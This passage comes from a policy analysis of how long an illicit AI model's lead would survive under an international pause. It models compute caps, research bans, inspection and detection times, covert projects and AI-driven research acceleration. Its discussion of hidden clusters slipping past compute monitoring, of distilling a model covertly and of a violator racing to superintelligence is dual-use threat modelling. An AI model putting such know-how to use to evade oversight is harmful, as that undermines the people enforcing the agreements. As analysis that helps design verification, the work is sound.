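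Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by importance, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a few matter far more than the rest. But the most valuable one, the Transformer, also took little compute to discover. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the compute at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval for a training run.

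The next big discovery may take more compute than past ones. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, and the compute used to develop a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5× a year. If that continued, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method that helps only at scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers limited to small runs might overlook it.

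How far r falls therefore depends mostly on whether states can enforce the ban on research itself. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which would be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. A ban that halved the pace, so that three years of progress took six, would double every wait in the table, from 4.2 years to 8.4 at 3× and from two years to four at 10×. If r fell to 1, the compute needed would never fall and the illicit model would stay out of reach.

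The research ban makes another illicit model harder to train, but it also prolongs the lead of one that already exists. It mainly restrains the states that obey it, since the holder of the existing model has already broken the agreement once and has strong reason to continue its research in secret.

### The holder gains too

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given capability takes less investment each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model each year, so the actors with the most compute can stay ahead as older capabilities spread.

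Suppose r is 10 and the holder can still train with 10^26 FLOP. After two years, a rival limited to 10^24 FLOP can match the original illicit model. By then, the holder could use the same methods to train a model that would once have taken 10^28 FLOP, so it still has a hundredfold advantage in compute. The gap would be wider if efficiency gains increase with scale or if the holder keeps some methods to itself. The holder can also use whatever other countries publish.

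If the holder loses its large cluster after the first run, it can't exploit the performance effect this way. The effect also matters less where ability has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so leaders have little room to pull ahead.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* roughly estimates the performance effect. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on its scale, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. States that continued their research but stopped increasing their training compute would therefore have a catch-up pace, v, of about 0.55 (0.3 divided by 0.55). If the holder stopped improving its model, a six-month lead would last about eleven months. These figures are very uncertain, because the estimates for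 fixed compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

### Improving a model that already exists

The holder can improve the finished model with post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct answers, or by giving it better tools and instructions, so it may not need another large training run. Ho's guide cites an estimate that a single post-training technique usually helps as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. The step to early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, helped about as much as multiplying training compute by 10 on science and mathematics tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that step was as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

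A 10× gain in algorithmic efficiency would make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27. If only the holder of the frontier model had the technique, a rival limited to 10^24 FLOP would face a thousandfold gap in effective compute instead of a hundredfold one. The rival would need three years instead of two to close the gap if its algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, and 6.3 years instead of 4.2 if it improved 3× a year.

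Rivals who know the technique can apply it to their own models, which cancels some or all of the holder's gain. The holder may keep some advantage, because a stronger model may benefit more from the same technique. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, seems to work poorly below a certain scale, since a model that never succeeds earns no rewards to learn from. It considers the evidence only suggestive.

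The holder also benefits because running costs are falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by about 5× to 10× a year for leading models. Part of that fall reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper looks only at open-weight models, which many firms can offer, and divides out the fall in hardware prices, leaving a fall of about 3× a year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown 2.6×. By that measure, each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier.

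If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 40 chips could do as much work after one year as 120 could at the start. After six months, the same 40 chips could do about 1.7 times as much work as at the start. So if containment keeps a model out of use but doesn't stop work on it, the holder may be able to run more copies when the delay ends.

But the old weights don't get cheaper to run without further work. The sceptical essay attributes most of the 3× to small models distilled from ever better large ones. The holder would have to distil a small model too, and it is well placed to do so because it has the illicit model to distil from. If the DistilBERT ratio of 3% held at this scale, which is far from certain, training a smaller copy would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is still above the MIRI cap, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could do it in only about five weeks.

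### The next violation is cheaper

Inspectors who seized the illicit model before anyone used it might never be sure that they had every copy. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and doubts that a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted a dangerous model. Even if inspectors found every copy, someone else could later train an equally capable model with less compute than the first one took.

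The following table shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to repeat a 10^26 FLOP training run at the speed the MIRI draft assumes. A site with that many chips is small enough that satellites might miss it.

| Years after the first run | Compute needed if r = 3 | Time on 1,000 H100s | Compute needed if r = 10 | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 years | 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 years |
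| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 months | 10^25 FLOP | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 months | 10^24 FLOP | 12 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 weeks | 10^23 FLOP | about a day |

At first, a violator with 1,000 chips would have to keep them running undetected for more than three years. A year later, at the faster rate, it would need four months. After two years the run would no longer exceed the cap, so an inspector who checked only total compute would find no violation. Barnett concludes that states would have to keep lowering the cap and monitoring smaller clusters, until compute limits were no longer workable. In his extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

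The table covers only the final training run. A real project also needs experiments, data, skilled people and knowledge of the improved methods. A research ban would slow the changes shown in both columns, and a small group working in secret might fall behind the best public methods.

But the first violation can help the next violator. The MIRI post on catch-up observes that once one project reaches a new level of ability, others know it is possible and have a reason to try. If inspectors publicise the seizure of an illicit model, they also reveal that someone was able to build it. If the methods leak, the next group can skip much of the experimentation. Keeping the training methods secret may therefore matter almost as much as securing the weights.

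## Does the advantage decay if compliant states have paused?

The lags of four to eight months between public models come from a race in which every developer keeps training. If an agreement has paused compliant states completely, their catch-up pace v is 0, and a six-month lead is still six months a year later. The lead begins to shrink only when those states resume development, which they have little reason to do before they find out about the illicit model.

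Few pauses would be that complete. If states only stopped enlarging their training runs, their continuing research would still shrink the lead, even if nobody noticed the illicit model. A ban on research like the one in the MIRI draft would bring v closer to 0.

### A six-month lead in a full pause

Suppose again that the lead is six months. Inspectors take three months to detect the illicit model, and compliant states take another two to restart their own development. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, and the results below are calculated from them, not taken from published estimates.

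For the first five months, nothing reduces the lead. After that, compliant states need L/v months to close it, so they draw level after

detection time + restart time + L/v

months. If they restart at the ordinary pace, that is 3 + 2 + 6, or month 11. If they manage only half that pace, perhaps because their research teams have dispersed, it is 3 + 2 + 12, or month 17. Both figures assume that the holder stands still, although it has a model that might help it to improve further.

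| Months to detect | Months to restart | Rivals draw level at full pace | Rivals draw level at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | month 11 | month 17 |
| 12 | 2 | month 20 | month 26 |
| 3 | 12 | month 21 | month 27 |
| never | never | never | never |

A pause also limits what containment can achieve. In a race, keeping the model out of use for five months uses up five months of a six-month lead, but in a full pause the holder is still six months ahead when it regains access. The delay then helps only if someone uses the time. Compliant states could restart development, and defenders could fix vulnerable software with the models they already have, which a ban on training new models doesn't prevent.

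### Catching a leader that has stopped

The arithmetic above treats v as a single number. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, breaks the follower's pace into parts. He models a leading and a following country that agree to pause, and asks how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if it secretly carried on. The violator starts behind in this scenario, but the same equations can describe compliant states chasing an illicit AI model.

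The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up methods that spread from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Its speed is

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month.

If the leader stops, the follower's own research still closes the same amount every month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, so it contributes less and less. The follower draws level after

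T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here u is δG₀/a, where G₀ is the gap at the moment the leader stops. In other words, u compares how much the follower was gaining from diffusion with how much it was gaining from its own research.

Suppose a follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.13, diffusion supplies 80% of its progress at first. Its speed drops as there is less left to copy, so catching up takes 12 months instead of the six it would take at the initial speed. The follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six. By the end it is moving at about a fifth of its original speed.

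The formula shows how this could happen but isn't evidence that it does. Nobody has directly measured what share of a follower's progress comes from diffusion. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, and calculated the share that would make them consistent. With the same catch-up time, the share would have to be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

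### Growing compute shortens the warning

The formula above holds the speed of the follower's own research constant. In the full model, each country's compute doubles every six months, even while it obeys the agreement. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every year.

During a pause that both countries respect, the capability gap between their models stays the same, but the time a secret project would need to close it shrinks, because a project that starts later has more chips. An inspector who looked only at the models would miss this change. Gan calculates that a follower who starts cheating on the first day of the pause reaches the leader's frozen frontier after 12 months. One who starts a year into the pause needs 8.61 months, and one who starts after two years needs 5.74.

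The cut is larger when the countries are more alike. The table shows four followers, all six months behind when the pause begins.

| Follower | Catch-up time if it cheats at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Gets 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
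| No diffusion, as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

More chips speed up a country's own research, but in this model they don't speed up diffusion. After two years, the first follower still needs 48% of its original catch-up time, while followers who rely entirely on their own research need only 28%. If the two countries start level, there is no warning period, because any secret advance puts the violator in front.

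Inspectors would therefore have to work faster as the pause went on. Gan gives the example of a violation that begins in month 12 and that inspectors detect ten months later. That would have been soon enough at the start of the pause, when the follower needed 12 months, but by then it has already overtaken. The five months assumed above for detection and restart would still be enough against the first follower in month 24, with less than a month to spare. They would be too long against the last one from the first day. (Gan counts detection time from the start of the secret work, so inspectors have the training period in which to notice something.)

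All of these figures describe a scenario, and Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The model assumes that progress from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. Doubling that to 36 months barely changes the catch-up time after two years, from 5.74 months to 5.80. The growth of compute has a much larger effect.

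### A leader nobody can copy

When the illicit model is ahead, compliant states can learn little from it because it is secret. How much this hurts them depends on how they were making progress before.

In Gan's model, a follower that gets 81% of its progress from diffusion catches up in 12 months. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens this to 14.9 months. If diffusion stops, the follower has only its own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. Putting that figure into the model's formula for a follower without diffusion gives a catch-up time of about 20 months.

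A compliant state that has as much research compute as the leader, and never depended on diffusion, still needs only 4.4 months to make up the six months by which it trails, because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. If its chips also kept accumulating during the five months before it restarted, the same formula gives 3.4 months, and the state would catch up in month 8 rather than month 11.

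One secret model could therefore be 4.4 months ahead of one country and 20 months ahead of another, even though both were six months behind by the usual measure. The leading American developers are probably closer to the first case, and a country whose laboratories mostly build on other people's methods is closer to the second. A long pause could move everyone towards the 20-month case if experienced researchers leave the field. Detection might let some methods spread again, since inspectors who find the model may also learn how the holder trained it.

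### Would compliant states restart?

The month-11 and month-17 figures hold only if compliant states restart once they know about the violation. In Gan's model, those states choose whether to restart, and the agreement depends on that choice.

The model gives each country a score for each outcome: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 for a country whose secret advance goes unanswered, and 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances. A country that detects a violation restarts development, because restarting scores 1.0 and waiting scores 0.6. A rival that foresees this must choose between a guaranteed 2.5 from pausing and a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0 from cheating. Pausing becomes the better choice once the chance of detection in time reaches about 32%. Monitoring at this level deters a country that calculates this way, but one that cheats anyway still succeeds about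 68% of the time.

As the warning time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep that chance at 32%, which raises the cost of monitoring until it exceeds what the countries gain from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, this happens in month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, and doubling it means the countries never reach an agreement.

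The agreement holds until month 18.9 only if the leader can restart at once. If restarting takes one month, it holds until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. Each month of restart time therefore shortens the agreement by about four months. This gives states that want a long pause some reason to keep their research teams and data centres ready, which may be hard to reconcile with a ban on the research.

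Gan chose the scores without evidence of how much countries value survival or control, so the dates are no more reliable than those choices. The results are more troubling if a race is as dangerous as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. A race from the start of the pause then carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause that both countries respect. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by restarting, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Restarting becomes the better choice only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

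This is a serious problem for an agreement like MIRI's, whose supporters expect advanced AI to be lethal. States that signed for that reason might well detect an illicit model and choose not to race against it, which would keep v at 0. They would have to rely on another response, such as seizing or destroying the holder's chips, because the lead wouldn't shrink by itself.

### Overtaking without winning

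A follower that overtakes a paused leader may still lose the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day, while the leader, unaware or unwilling to respond, pauses for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader after a year, but the leader is still first to reach the final milestone, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader reaches it in month 39.6, less than four months after resuming work.

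The leader can do this because its compute has doubled six times during the pause, which makes its research eight times as fast. Work that would have taken 18 months at the start now takes 3.6 months. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research is slow.

This result depends on the follower being weak. A rival that had the same capability and compute as the leader and cheated from the start would reach the final milestone in 18 months, long before the leader restarted. Gan also points out that the result matters only if finishing first is what counts. If the follower can do lasting harm with a temporary lead, it has about two years to try.

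A leader that slows down instead of stopping is in a much better position. In the simple version of the model, the follower never overtakes as long as the leader progresses at least as fast as the follower would through its own research. For the follower that depends mostly on diffusion, that means a v of about 0.13. The leader could sustain this with less than 1% of its compute, compared with the 50% it devotes to capability research at full speed. A small amount of permitted progress would therefore prevent a weak violator from getting ahead, though the gap and the warning time would still shrink.

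### A hidden project in Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a pause with continuing progress is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026). In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030 without the deal. In the plan, compliant states keep adding chips, and companies train better models in inspected data centres, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. They stop for several years once models match top human experts, in the mid-2030s. All AI research is public.

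Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a plan that assumes one side may cheat anyway. Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, also contributed some of the plan's text. According to the summary, inspectors could trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and a project using the other 1.5% would need "north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage.

One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about a 400th of the world's AI computing power and about a 200th of the share used for research and development.

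*Plan A* (Larsen 2026) estimates that such a shortage of compute would slow the project drastically. Its best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long to get through the period in which AI speeds up its own development (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times). If that ratio holds for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 times as long (range 12 to 64), so a year's work would take decades. *Plan A* gives a lower estimate of somewhat more than a decade, presumably because the project can use everyone else's published methods.

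Readers objected, and one asked why a covert project should need more than ten years to do one year of work, since superintelligence is only about a year away when the pause takes hold in the version of the scenario without a deal. The same reader pointed out that the project would get almost every new algorithm from public research.

One of the authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have far too little. The author conceded that some algorithmic progress would leak, and gave this as a main reason for seeking progress through more compute instead of better algorithms. A covert project could learn algorithms from papers, but it would still need its own hardware. Regulators would also steer companies towards methods that work only at large scale, which would be of little use to a small project.

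The reply is reasonable if compute matters as much as Larsen estimates. But he says his colleagues had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The sixfold slowdown is also uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how fast software is improving. If better algorithms contribute more than the authors think, publishing them helps the covert project more than they expect.

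The covert project falls behind in this scenario because the compliant states keep improving their models. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 500,000 H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 12 days. A project of that size might soon be well ahead of states that had frozen their own models at 2026 levels.

In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors says that a covert project with 100,000 graphics chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring more under a full halt. The author imagines that by 2040, talks about restarting AI development have dragged on for years, while the covert project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and is a few years away from fully automating AI research.

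Another participant doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress that much, and guessed that they could at most halve its pace. That would weaken a pause, but it would also erode an illicit model's lead. At half pace (v = 0.5), compliant states would match a six-month lead after a year, even if they detected nothing.

### How long does a restart take?

Two months is an optimistic figure for a restart because it assumes that the chips, data centres and research teams still exist and only need permission to resume. Some supporters of a long pause want to remove those things. The participant who doubted that governments could control algorithms proposed destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. The participant guessed that if the agreement then collapsed, states would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced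 models again.

That would make a surprise race much less likely, but it would also leave compliant states with no quick way to respond to an illicit model that had survived. If they took three months to detect the model, ten years to rebuild and six months to catch up, they would match it 129 months, or nearly eleven years, after it was finished.

The same participant believes that most graphics chips fail after about five years, so unless the holder could replace parts of a hidden cluster, it would still have the weights but fewer and fewer chips to run them. The participant also argued that in a world with few advanced chips and robots, a holder would have to build up industry before it could use a superior model for conquest, and that others would notice. This makes sense for a military build-up, but less so for a cyberattack, which needs no factories.

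Plan A, by contrast, lets chips accumulate while holding back the software that would make full use of them, so compliant states could restart very fast. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that they could restart too fast. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes a self-accelerating burst of AI research about five times as fast. Davidson therefore calculates that if the deal broke down in 2033, the burst would run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal, and in 2040 about 600 times as fast. A burst that would have lasted a year might be over in two weeks in 2033, or in a single day in 2040.

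Unused algorithms would also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies may research new methods but must publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned methods at once.

Spare capacity helps compliant states catch up with an illicit model. If the factor of 25 applied to catching up too, they could close a six-month lead in about a week. Almost all of the holder's advantage would then come from the months before those states restarted, so detecting the model early and deciding promptly to restart would be far more valuable than research speed. The factor probably applies only if the states' own models can already do most of the research, since chips alone don't produce new ideas.

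But a violator with access to some of those idle chips would speed up too. Davidson worries that a single project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, in which case even detection within a few days might come too late. The three months that the six-month example allows for detection would then be too long. Each country would also have a reason to move first if it suspected another was about to.

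*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that an ineffective pause can leave a country worse off than before. The country may have used up its lead over other actors and its political support for pausing, and the world may have more idle compute. A simple slowdown is still probably better than nothing, according to the essay.

Davidson's alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. Gan's model supports the first part. If compute doubled every three months during the pause instead of every six, the agreement would become unsustainable in month 10.9 rather than month 18.9, so slower growth in compute should make the agreement last longer. Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A could limit compute instead of algorithms and thinks that version might be easier to enforce.

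The drawback is that software leaks more easily than hardware. Compliant states would keep advancing, which would reduce an illicit model's lead, but its holder could use many of the same improvements. Davidson is not sure which approach is safer. He would start by limiting chips, because states could build more later if they changed their minds, whereas persuading governments to destroy very expensive data centres and factories would be much harder.

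## Can the holder use the model to extend its lead?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the holder stands still while its rivals catch up. It could instead put the illicit model to work on AI research, then use the results to improve the model or train a better one. The holder's pace, s, is then above 0, and the lead after t months is

L + (s − v) × t

Suppose the holder starts with the same six-month lead and compliant states advance at the ordinary frontier pace (v = 1). If the holder advances twice as fast (s = 2), its lead grows to 12 months after half a year. If it advances at half the ordinary pace (s = 0.5), its lead shrinks to three months after half a year and is gone after a year.

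A holder that progresses more slowly than its rivals can still make its lead last longer. When s is below v, the lead lasts L/(v − s) months, which is 12 months at s = 0.5 and 60 months at s = 0.9. If compliant states have paused completely, any progress by the holder increases its lead over them.

The rule treats s as constant, but it might rise as each improved model does better research, or fall as the easy improvements run out.

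### Does progress accelerate or fade?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do every job in AI research and run on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more of these systems, which then find further improvements, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

In a toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its first two papers double the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in 1.5 months. If each later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before,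 the number of researchers becomes infinite in month 8. Physical limits would prevent this, though nobody knows how far off they are.

Whether progress accelerates depends on whether each doubling of software takes more or less than twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson express this as a returns parameter, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. They call it r, but this report uses ρ because r already stands for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling takes 2^(1/ρ − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if ρ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

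| Field | Central estimate of ρ | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Logic-puzzle (satisfiability) solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 |

Image recognition is probably the best guide to modern AI, but its 90% range for ρ runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so ρ could be above or below 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is roughly 1 to 4, partly because they allow for post-training and new abilities. Either might double ρ, but no one has measured these effects well.

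Progress can be fast for a while even if it later slows. In one of their examples, ρ is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The AI systems make about five years of ordinary progress in the first year, 1.5 in the second and one in the third. If rivals progressed at v = 1, a holder in that position would extend a six-month lead to four and a half years by the end of the first year and to five years by the end of the second. Rivals would then need many years to catch up, even though the feedback had fizzled.

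### Experiments need chips

The estimates of ρ come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. If that growth caused much of the progress, progress on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than the estimates suggest. Some evidence suggests that compute is scarce even at the richest companies. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to one kind of training on that class of model fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. This suggests that researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

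Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model a world in which experiments are the only limit. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments, then

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Steady progress then requires ever more compute, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of METR's time horizons.

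The same equation shows what happens to a developer whose stock of chips stops growing. Suppose λ is 1, λ/β is 0.95 (an estimate Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI), and algorithmic efficiency had been improving 3.5× a year (their own estimate). The growth rate of efficiency would fall to about 60% of its old level after six months and 43% after a year.

This doesn't refute Eth and Davidson, because Whitfill and colleagues assume the bottleneck and say that their model rules out a software-only acceleration. They tested one part of the model and found that, within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizons rose with training compute at about the same rate, as the model requires. But this result doesn't show whether more researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

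Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a method halves the compute needed to train a small model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop bad ones sooner, and use small runs to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning needs few large experiments.

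An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper gives research labour a weight of about two thirds and experiments a weight of one third. If AI systems supply all the labour, doubling software doubles the labour but not the computing power. The effective returns are then only two thirds of ρ, so progress accelerates only if ρ is above 1.5. Image recognition, at 1.4, falls just short. If each doubling of software also halves the computing power a useful experiment needs, the threshold goes back to 1. The disagreement therefore depends in large part on whether small experiments remain useful as models improve. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found give some reason to doubt that they will.

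### How much research can AI do now?

In November, a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) finish the work researchers give them. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that agents failed 75% of coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. This weakness would matter to a holder with few chips, which would need to run its model with less computing power.

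By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every one worked by a human. But people still chose the research priorities, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

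Choosing the right experiments may matter more than running many of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate agent wrote the code in every test. Each model had up to 40 hours on one H100. The researchers compared each model with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

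This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the faster rate continued, a model six months ahead of its rivals would get about four times as much out of each experiment as their best model. At the older rate, it would get only about 1.3 times as much. The older rate may be more accurate, because the sudden change disappears when Jaffe and Sherburn measure the models' final results instead of their efficiency. The experiments were also tiny, and good judgement about a 40-hour run may not carry over to one that takes months on thousands of chips.

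Models seem weaker at deciding what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research using only literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often picked similar broad directions but did much worse at matching concrete approaches. This test may underrate the models slightly, because a good idea need not resemble what humans published.

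### From faster tasks to a faster frontier

An agent that finishes a researcher's task in minutes speeds up the whole field by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before, so the researcher is at most twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, estimates how much of the speedup is lost at each later step. In her simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so researchers must work four times as fast to find better methods twice as fast. Better methods are only one source of progress, since developers also use more training compute. To double the overall pace, AI would have to make researchers about four to nine times as productive, and more later on, because good ideas get harder to find.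 Her best guess for Anthropic is now about ten times, close to the 12 times its staff report informally.

The best direct evidence that the frontier is advancing faster is METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are improving at about twice their earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, scores had grown 1.4 times as fast.

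Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI finds that ECI scores began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and well before AI could do much research. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but the public can't check its reasons for crediting AI because Anthropic redacted them.

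Predictions of how much AI will speed up AI progress haven't been very reliable. Mowshowitz points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Current models are therefore good evidence that s can be above 0, but not that a model can keep advancing by itself.

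### What can a holder with few chips do?

Anthropic has thousands of skilled staff and some of the largest data centres in the world. A holder in hiding may have neither. A shortage of chips would slow the holder whichever side is right about software feedback, because it needs chips both to run AI researchers and to run their experiments. If a hundredth of the chips means a hundredth of the AI researchers and experiments, a doubling that would take a leading developer one month would take the holder 100 months. If research speed rises only with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the doubling would take the holder ten months.

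Cotra's model gives a rough idea of s. Suppose the illicit model gives the holder ten times the research labour of a leading developer without AI help, but the holder can't enlarge its training runs. Cotra's figures imply that better methods supply roughly 60% of ordinary progress. The holder's pace is then 0.6 × √(10 × its share of a leading developer's experiment compute), where 1 is the frontier pace before AI help.

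| Holder's experiment compute, relative to a leading developer's | s | Lead after a year if v = 1 | If v = 0.5 | If v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.9 | 17 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| One tenth | 0.6 | 1 month | 7 months | 13 months |
| One hundredth | 0.19 | none (gone in month 8) | 2 months | 8 months |

These figures are illustrative, and the lower rows are probably too generous because they assume that a holder with few chips can still run enough copies of the model to multiply its labour tenfold. OpenAI's median researcher already uses about $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and a small site might not be able to supply that much per person for a large team. Larsen estimates that the work takes six times as long with a tenth of the compute, which would also lower s in the second row.

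A holder with only 1,000 H100s probably could not carry out large new training runs, so it could improve its existing model only through post-training and better tools. Nobody knows how many gains as large as the step to reasoning models remain.

The table also assumes that the compliant states work without AI. If they are allowed to use their own models for research, they could reach a pace of 2, as Anthropic may have done. Even a holder with as many experiment chips as a leading developer would then slowly lose ground. The illicit model gives the holder an advantage only to the extent that it helps with research more than the rivals' own models do.

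### The value of other people's research

A holder might make 0.6 months of progress per month, half of it from research that compliant states publish, while those states make 0.8. Its lead would then shrink by 0.2 months each month. If those states banned AI research and their pace fell to 0.1, the holder would lose their ideas and slow to 0.3, but its lead would grow by 0.2 months each month. The ban would help the holder because it would slow the compliant states more.

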